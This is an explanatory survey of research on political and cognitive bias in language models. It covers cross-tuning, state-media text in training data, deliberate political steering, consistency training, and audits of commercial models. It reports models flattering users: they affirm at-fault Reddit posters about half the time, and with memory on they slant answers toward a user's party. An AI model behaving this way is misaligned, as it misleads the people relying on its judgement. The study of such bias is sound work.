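Itzhak's team used two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute and T5-11B from Google. OLMo's public dataset for supervised fine-tuning is Tulu 2, which consists of conversations, and T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The team fine-tuned each model on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, an OLMo and a T5 fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases. If they come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should resemble each other whichever dataset was used. The team ran each combination with three random seeds, which control chance factors such as the order of the examples, producing 12 models.

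They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. Each score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, they asked the model how much to allocate to some purpose, but in one version they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. A positive score, up to 1, means the answer moved towards the irrelevant number, and 0 means the number had no consistent effect.

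Several of these biases could distort the analysis of a dispute. If Ruth mentions a friend whose brother pays 80% of their mother's bills, anchoring could raise the share the model suggests for Daniel. "Daniel covers half the bill" and "Daniel leaves half the bill to his sister" describe the same split, but a model with a framing bias might judge him differently depending on which wording it reads. In-group bias, which favours members of one's own group, could affect how it analyses a quarrel between colleagues and outsiders, or between two countries.

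Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between the points. The silhouette score below shows how well a grouping fits, from 1 for tight, separate groups to about 0 for overlapping ones.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
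| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

Grouping the models by base model fits their biases best. The team found the same pattern in six models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that these biases come mainly from pretraining.

The base model made more difference than the fine-tuning data, but neither explains much of the variation between models. Models with different base models were only 12% further apart than models that shared one, and models with different fine-tuning data were only 4% further apart than models that shared it. Differences between T5 and OLMo also can't be attributed to pretraining text alone, because the two differ in architecture and size. The second result is useful because Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, though their fine-tuning was less controlled.

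One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one part of this test, both base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When the team swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. The base model therefore largely determined the direction of the bias, even though the bias became visible only after fine-tuning. A researcher who had only compared each model before and after fine-tuning would probably have attributed the bias entirely to fine-tuning. Qwen's base model could likewise have contributed to the lean towards China that Bladon and Bent found in the chat model but not in the base model.

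The experiment did not cover preference tuning or political lean. Neither set of examples was designed to reduce these biases, so the result shows how much bias remains after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A developer who was trying to remove a bias might leave far less of it.

### Adding partisan text

Continuing a model's pretraining on chosen text takes much less computation than starting again. In an early experiment of this kind, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then had the models respond to the 62 statements of the political compass, a popular online test that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10.

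Further training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, on the liberal side. Most other changes were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the model to either extreme.

Feng's team then fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on identical examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions trained on left-leaning text were one or two percentage points better at classifying hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people. They were also stricter about false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient about those from left-leaning media, while versions trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. Identical fine-tuning had not removed the differences created by the earlier training text. An adviser in a dispute should avoid this kind of double standard, though the experiment is weak evidence of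 the size of the effect in a modern assistant because these models only filled in blanks or labelled passages.

### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced government-approved text from Chinese newspapers into training data and tested how it affects a model. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched for long stretches of text matching these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set drawn from Common Crawl.

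About 3.1 million documents matched, 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other websites had copied the wording. A developer who blocked the official sites would keep most of this text.

To test its effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. One version was trained on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions. They asked each one 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of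 a version with no added text.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The other news and the web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. The difference between scripted and other news suggests that the scripted wording had an effect beyond that of the subjects covered. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model with no added text said yes, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

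The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some written tokens with Chinese. It also changed answers in English. Two people on opposite sides of an international dispute could therefore get different accounts from the same model if they asked in different languages.

The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in commercial training. The scripted articles came at the very end of Llama's pretraining, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The 80% figure also measures only how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

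Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into a common language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is about what chance would produce.

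The team then tested models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the study's authors, later repeated the test with newer models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Other differences between these countries, including what private citizens dare to write online, could also contribute to the pattern. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it can't show how much of the pattern state media explain.

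English training text also contains state media. Among state-media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). The rest came from state media with more editorial freedom, so the increase doesn't mean that state media make up a larger share of English text overall.

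### Does training for truth favour the left?

Developers can also change what they reward. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. To test whether training on facts instead of preferences would make a model more neutral, they trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones.

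One experiment trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each of four sets of facts, including school science and claims based on Wikipedia, after removing the few political items found in them. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

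The results by topic don't fit very well with one possible explanation of the tilt, that left-leaning statements are more often true. The tilt on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong, was less than a third as large as the tilt on labour unions. On the death penalty and taxation, the reward models scored the right-leaning statements higher. Whether to have a death penalty depends largely on values, so training on school science shouldn't push the models toward either side. If this explanation is right, a developer who uses evidence as the baseline should count the tilt on questions of fact as accuracy.

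The models may instead have picked up differences in wording. Fulay's team tested this with a much simpler model that scored statements by short sequences of words. The simpler model reproduced the pattern for only one of the four datasets, which contained basic facts generated by other language models. Base models might also have learned during pretraining to associate a factual style with left-leaning views, so that rewarding one also rewards the other. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing.

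To help separate these explanations, Fulay and colleagues could also have trained the same base models to reward something unrelated to truth, such as correct spelling, but they didn't. If those models had also favoured the left, truthfulness could not be the cause. The study shows that training on apparently neutral facts can produce a political tilt, but not that learning to tell true from false creates it.

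### Changing a model's politics in five languages

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) deliberately gave models a political lean. Before doing so, they tested 15 existing models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on the 239 policy statements that Ceron's team had used. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse. These models expressed much the same opinions in every language, although they supported environmental protection somewhat more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

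Similar answers could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all five languages, or that its separate opinions in each language happen to match. To find out which, Weeber's team used DPO to train two of the models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They trained one version of each model to favor left-wing answers and another to favor right-wing ones. Each training set had 20,000 examples and rewarded agreement as often as disagreement, so that a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

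On most issues, both models moved in the intended direction, and by almost the same amount in all five languages. A developer who changes a model's political lean in English may therefore also change its answers in German or Italian.

This may not hold for languages that are further apart. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), a study of American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, found that the language of the prompt affected bias on China-related issues more than the model's country of origin did, but that the country of origin mattered more on US governance and foreign policy. In Waight's experiment, the spread was also strongest between languages with similar writing systems. Those results come from different kinds of training and testing, so it isn't clear whether the distance between languages explains the difference.

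Weeber and colleagues also asked their models to write opinionated summaries on four issues. Almost all the versions wrote left-leaning text, though those given right-wing training leaned left the least. The training examples used the same question templates as the main test, so the models may have learned how to answer that kind of question more thoroughly than they learned a new political outlook.

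### Training a model to treat both sides alike

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked directly on written answers. Their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards a model for treating opposing sides equally. It targets slant in how an answer presents a subject, which can exist even if the model never states an opinion.

The test used 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, a model had to make the same kind of case about both subjects, for example that each is good or that each is wrong. A language model then judged the answers on two metrics. For Sentiment Consistency, which measures how similarly a model frames the two subjects, the judge looked for 38 techniques, such as hedging the facts that favour one side while stating the other side's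 facts flatly. Helpfulness Consistency measures whether each answer does what the prompt asked.

A model could score well on either metric alone for bad reasons. It can have high Sentiment Consistency because it hedges every answer, which makes it nearly useless, or high Helpfulness Consistency because it writes whatever propaganda the user requests. The name Helpfulness Consistency is also a little misleading, because the metric is an average of helpfulness scores. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both.

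The team trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on about 500 prompts for each metric. For helpfulness, the prompts asked how good or bad a position was, and a judge rewarded direct and substantial answers. For sentiment, the prompts asked the model to describe a controversial topic. The judge compared each answer with two prepared replies, one subtly slanted to the left and the other to the right, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them.

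To discourage evasive answers, the team multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. A balanced and helpful answer scores 4 × 3 = 12 points. A helpful answer with a slight slant scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is more than the 4 × 1 = 4 for a balanced but evasive answer.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
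| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model had the highest scores on both metrics. Its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45% to 62% depending on which of four models was the judge, but it ranked first with all four. Instructions alone made Claude more balanced but less helpful, so they were not a substitute for training.

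The training also changed behaviour that it did not directly reward. On a separate test of paired political requests, the share that the model handled even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%, and refusals fell from 4% to zero. Another test used forced choices to estimate the rate at which a model would trade lives in one group for lives in another. Before the training, Qwen's choices valued white people's lives more than those of every other racial group tested, typically by about 38 to 1. Afterwards the ratio was about 3 to 1.

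The model's policy preferences also became more moderate, moving from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney scores +9.5. They were still on the Democratic side, so the model did not need neutral preferences to write in a more balanced way.

The method depends heavily on what the judge counts as balance. The midpoint between a left-wing and a right-wing reply isn't necessarily the position the evidence best supports. The judge's list of techniques gives some protection because it includes false balance, which means giving equal weight to unequal arguments. The choice of pairs is also debatable. Karl Marx is paired with Adam Smith, and systemic racism with rugged individualism, and honest accounts of such different subjects might well differ in tone.

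The helpfulness reward could do harm in a private quarrel, because it trains a model to answer "Tell me how bad this is" with a direct case against the target. If Ruth asks how badly her brother has behaved, she may need to hear that he doesn't know about her reduced hours. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy by using a flattering reply and a contrarian one as the two extremes. That would suit Ruth better, but the midpoint between them would still be wrong whenever the user is right.

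### How far fine-tuning can undo pretraining

Fine-tuning that isn't aimed at a bias often leaves much of it in place. Giving Feng's models identical fine-tuning did not remove their double standards, and fine-tuning Llama on ordinary English instructions did not remove the slant it had acquired from scripted news. In the cross-tuning experiment, the base model had more influence on the pattern of biases than the fine-tuning examples.

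Fine-tuning aimed at a bias can have a much larger effect, even with little data. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 prompts nearly tripled Qwen's Sentiment Consistency. The Meta team's rubric experiment, which also changed what a judge rewards, had a smaller effect. The cross-tuning result therefore doesn't show that developers are stuck with whatever their web text contains.

The changes were less complete on tests that were less like the training. Weeber's right-trained models still mostly wrote left-leaning summaries, and Qwen still had left-leaning policy preferences after its writing had become more balanced. The training method may partly explain this. Weeber's, Phan's and Waight's teams all used LoRA, as Itzhak's did in its main experiment. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might change the models more,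 although Itzhak's team found that the base model's influence persisted in fully fine-tuned models too.

None of these experiments shows whether fine-tuning removes a bias or only makes it less likely to appear. Researchers could test this directly by applying consistency training in English to Waight's Llama model, whose added slant has a known source. They could then question the model in Chinese, fine-tune it again on unrelated material, and see whether it goes back to giving favourable answers about the government.

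## Audits of how finished models handle political disputes

Researchers outside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI can't retrain those companies' models, so they test the finished products. They send a model a large set of political prompts and score the replies. In 2026, the results of audits of OpenAI's models alone ranged from "mostly neutral" to "97% Democratic". The audits tested different model versions, but they also used different tasks, and the choice of task strongly affects the result.

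### Asked to name a candidate

On October 21, 2026, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races for Congress and governor. The forced-choice prompt named the race but not the candidates, and told the model to pick one person without hedging or just describing both sides. Convovo used the API, which lets programmers send text directly to a model, and let both models search the web. It asked each question three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

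*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林承志, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists results from Convovo's published data. When the models picked a candidate from one of the two big parties, GPT picked the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 91.7% of the time. These percentages leave out refusals.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
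| Anything else, including independents | 13 | 24 |

GPT chose Democrats in 75% of all its answers, and Grok chose Republicans in 66%. The lean is very large by either measure. The races included safe seats for both parties, so a model that followed local opinion would have chosen different parties in different districts. A model that judged the candidates individually would have been unlikely to choose the same party almost every time.

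But small changes in the set-up altered the behaviour a lot. Convovo ran the test again with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. This time Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, it's unclear whether the missing search or the added names made Grok refuse. The ChatGPT and Grok chat apps also refused when Convovo gave them the original question.

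### Asked to write something

Voters ask chatbots for speeches, essays or lists of arguments far more often than they ask them to pick a side. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use before the Swedish election of September 2026 in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They collected 97 policy proposals from three popular online voter guides, added 10 of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks based on real requests. Each combination had three versions, which called the proposal a good idea, called it a bad idea, or did neither.

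Six models together produced 148,302 texts in Swedish. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a five-step scale, which the researchers turned into scores from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). The table covers the neutral version of the prompts. The last four columns give the average distance between a model's score and a party's position, so a lower number means closer agreement.

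| Model | Issues with mostly balanced text | Issues with mostly one-sided support | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
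| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Four of the eight parties are shown, ordered from left to right. The centre-left Social Democrats are the closest party to each of the six models, though Grok is almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the gaps between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology summarised the results in the title of its press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

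That summary is probably too generous, because the study's design pushes models towards the centre. Some of the "neutral" prompts were not neutral. The study's example is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows that prompt will argue for the euro. This may be why no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. It would also explain why, leaving Grok aside, the models' essays on average favoured both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are proposals from opposite sides of the debate. A model that argues for whatever the prompt proposes will end up near the centre as long as the proposals come from both sides.

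The distances have a similar weakness, because a party's position on an issue is always ±1 or ±2, never 0. Perfectly balanced text is therefore between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to whichever party most often answered "agree" rather than "completely agree". GPT, which wrote balanced text on most issues, was between 1.52 and 1.78 points from all eight parties. It was closest to the Social Democrats, but that may reflect their milder answers in the voter guides more than any political leaning in GPT.

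The finding about Grok is more reliable because all six models had the same prompts, so a general tendency to agree with the prompt can't explain the differences between them. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the act, leaning conservative on both. The widest gap was on a proposal to require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the other five averaged −0.03. Grok was also more favourable to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and imprisoning children.

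Bruinsma's team had not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones, and Gemini came from the same company as one of the six models it judged. "The middle" also means the middle of Swedish politics, so the same text on health care could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar set-up in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

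### The same issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger's *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* used the same kind of writing task to compare two languages. The researchers sorted about 13,400 American and Chinese news articles by subject and chose 60 issues, half about the United States and half about China. Combining each issue with 100 writing tasks, three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the judge, but this time the researchers first compared it with human labels on 500 texts, and it did well in both languages.

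On the China-related issues, all four models wrote more favourably in Chinese.

| Model | Only favourable, English | Only favourable, Chinese | Mostly or only critical, English | Mostly or only critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

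GPT-4o-mini, an American model, wrote more one-sidedly favourable texts in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English, so the maker's nationality alone did not predict which model would be more one-sided. The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese, though never more than about 5% of the time.

On US-related issues, the Chinese models became more critical when they wrote in Chinese, with the share of critical texts rising from about 19% to 30%, while the American models became slightly less critical. These averages are harder to interpret because on some US-related subjects, such as closer ties between China and Russia, a favourable text isn't favourable to the United States.

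Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and origin by changing one, holding the other fixed, and measuring how far the distribution of labels shifted, on a scale where 0 means no shift. The average shift was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, a statistically significant but small difference. Language mattered most for China's domestic politics and international image.

The audit measures differences between texts, but not their accuracy. The Chinese models wrote more favourably or more neutrally about the treatment of Uyghurs than the American ones did, but a text labelled "neutral" on that subject could have left out well-documented facts.

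### Asked from people's own accounts

All these audits send prompts from a blank account, while a regular user of ChatGPT may have a long history that the system can draw on. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit that used real users' accounts. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 Americans in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions through their accounts. It asked each question four times, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off.

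The researchers asked each question twice with memory and twice without it, because ChatGPT's answer changes each time. They measured how far answers with memory differed from answers without it, then subtracted the difference between two answers in the same setting. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being shown which answers had used memory.

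With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The project's other figures imply that this is a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, which nobody would notice in a single reply. But the average would be about the same if one answer in 36 moved three points towards the user's party and the rest didn't move. At least one answer did move that far. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3, which recommended the Democratic candidate, with memory on.

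The judges found only two such recommendations among 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers saw no substantial change in sources or tone.

The answers given to Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, so an audit that averaged over all users could find no lean even though both groups were getting slanted answers. The experiment may also understate the effect of knowing who is asking, because even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location. The results are preliminary, and people willing to install a research extension may not be typical users. Still, the direction fits the larger effect that the Meta team found when it gave models invented user profiles.

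### Does a forced answer reveal anything?

In response to the Convovo test, OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that API tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT. The evidence mostly supports this. The app refused to answer Convovo's question, and ChatGPT almost never endorsed anyone in the Princeton audit.

A test by *The Washington Post* met the same objection. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the Post found that every chatbot it tested leaned left, including Grok, and that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments. The Post had told the models to answer in at most 30 words, which leaves room for one argument, perhaps two, so a model that would otherwise cover both sides at length may have to drop one. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, according to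 Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*.

Defenders of forced tests can reply that hedging may hide a lean without removing it. An adviser might set out both sides of every policy but choose the left-wing one whenever someone insists on a choice, and few conservatives would call that adviser neutral. Even in a hedged answer, the lean could affect which argument comes first or which objection gets an answer. It could also matter directly in products that companies build on the API, because those products don't come with the chat app's refusals.

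Grok's forced choices and longer text leaned the same way, while GPT's matched much less well. Grok favoured Republicans when Convovo forced it to choose, and it wrote more conservatively than other models in Swedish. GPT chose Democrats almost without exception in one test but wrote balanced text on 77 of 107 issues in the other. This comparison is weak because the versions, countries and languages all differed. A researcher could make a better one by giving the same version of a model the same issues in both formats. Until someone does, a forced choice is decent evidence that a model leans in a particular direction, but poor evidence of how slanted an ordinary answer will be.

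Another approach is to ask ordinary people to judge the slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the format, because the researchers tried to get the sort of answers typical users would see. But the method uses public perception as the baseline, so raters may see a lean in an answer that reports the evidence correctly if one party dislikes that evidence.

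### How the companies define even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias by five faults that a single answer can have. The model may present a political opinion as its own, cover only one side where several legitimate views exist, amplify the user's charged language, dismiss the user's viewpoint, or refuse a political question without a good reason. Under this definition, a model can hardly answer Convovo's prompt without showing bias, since naming a candidate is a political opinion and declining might count as an unjustified refusal.

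OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with 1 the most biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was small on calmly worded questions and moderate on angry ones, and angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. The test did not cover web search, which Convovo had turned on.

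OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show any sign of political bias. But most real replies are about non-political subjects, such as recipes or code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair requesting the same kind of help from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in pairs. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

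| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The ranking isn't quite fair to GPT-5, because Claude ran with its usual standing instructions, which ask for balance, while GPT-5 ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Separately, Anthropic counted how often models acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in only 46% of its replies, the highest figure of any model.

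Anthropic used its own model, Claude, as the grader, which could have skewed the results. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, while two human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. The models' agreement doesn't prove that the grades were accurate, since both may overlook the same things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked.

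Anthropic was still using the measure in 2026. Ahead of the midterms, its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) set the goal of answers that are "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced". AI Productivity reports that the scores published with the update were 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. Phan's team gave Opus 4.7 a score of 39% for Sentiment Consistency. Both Opus scores can be right, because Sentiment Consistency is stricter and covers subtle differences in framing.

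Paired prompts can't detect every kind of bias. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the Democrat in every race. It could also get full marks while flattering Democrats and Republicans equally, giving each side a polished version of what it already believed. OpenAI's rule against amplifying the user's stance addresses part of this second problem. Stray's team and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* both propose measuring approval among people on each side, which neither company's test does.

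### When equal treatment and evidence conflict

A model that follows the evidence should say that fraud did not decide the 2020 US presidential election, though Donald Trump and many of his supporters say it did. Courts rejected nearly all the lawsuits that alleged fraud, and recounts in contested states confirmed that Joe Biden had won. The model can also explain what people found suspicious and what investigators learned.

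An auditor might use a pair of prompts, one asking for the case that fraud decided the election and the other for the case that it didn't. Anthropic's graders look for similar depth and strength of evidence in both replies. The model can achieve that only by overstating the first case or weakening the second. If it reports the evidence accurately in both, the replies look uneven and the model gets a lower score.

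Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their rules on balance. Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate on every topic. OpenAI's rule about covering one side applies only where multiple legitimate viewpoints exist. Answers to settled questions are therefore supposed to follow the evidence, but someone has to decide which questions are settled.

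Separating fact from value is easy enough for the 2020 election but harder for one of the Princeton audit's questions, "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Tariffs, like the carbon tax, raise questions of both kinds. A judge scoring an answer from −3 to +3 might record a well-supported finding about prices as a slant against the Republicans.

### What federal buyers may purchase

The US government has put both standards into its purchasing rules. Fortune (2025) reports that a July 2025 executive order bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. The Post quotes the order as also calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public.

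Truthfulness and neutrality are compatible on most subjects, but they may conflict on the 2020 election if neutral means acceptable to both parties. In that case, much depends on who judges the answers. It also matters which audit counts as proof, because a company could cite a 95% score on paired prompts while a critic cited a 97% preference for one party's candidates. Axios noted in October 2025, in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, that it still wasn't clear how companies could comply.

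### Why an audit can't find the training stage

Grok's Republican choices could have come from a bias in its pretraining text, in the example answers and ratings used to fine-tune it, or in the web pages it found when it searched. Convovo also noticed that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. That is enough room for several hundred words of instructions, which could have had the same effect.

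Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, links Grok's results to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his own political views more closely. This is plausible, but a company can pursue that aim through training data, ratings or standing instructions, and the model's output doesn't show which it used. Bruinsma and colleagues caution that patterns like theirs may reflect safety policies, system instructions, training data or post-training decisions.

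Comparing audits over time doesn't show where a model's bias comes from either. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. A year later, Grok was picking Republicans. xAI may have changed the model's training or its instructions, or the two tests may have measured different things.

Auditors can isolate causes that they can switch on and off, as the Princeton team did with memory and Lim and Röttger did with language. Turning memory off leaves the trained model unchanged, so the shift towards the user's party must come from the information the system had about that user. The language comparison doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference. Models might write more warmly about China in Chinese because of the Chinese text in their pretraining data, as Waight's experiment suggests, or because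 their developers fine-tuned them differently in the two languages. Distinguishing these explanations would require the base models and intermediate versions, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4o-mini.

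## Audits of how models assign blame in personal conflicts

Opinion polls do not cover individual quarrels, such as one between two siblings, so researchers who audit advice on personal conflicts need another standard. Most use the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users vote on who is at fault in other people's quarrels.

### Readers who vote on blame

A forum user posts an account of a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with one of five labels: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. This gives researchers thousands of real disputes with verdicts attached. People also describe a quarrel to the forum much as they would to a chatbot.

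The verdicts have limits. Readers hear only one side, so if Ruth posted about the carer's bill, they wouldn't learn that Daniel doesn't know about her lost hours unless somebody asked. The voters are self-selected, and their norms are largely American and Western. Other people often disagree with them. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Americans posts where Reddit's top comment had blamed the poster. The participants thought the poster was not in the wrong 27% of the time. A Reddit verdict is therefore like an opinion poll with an unusual sample, so a model that disagrees with it may still be right.

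### Half of the posters whom readers had blamed

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. In the paper's later experiments, people became surer that they were right after reading sycophantic AI responses or chatting with a sycophantic model.

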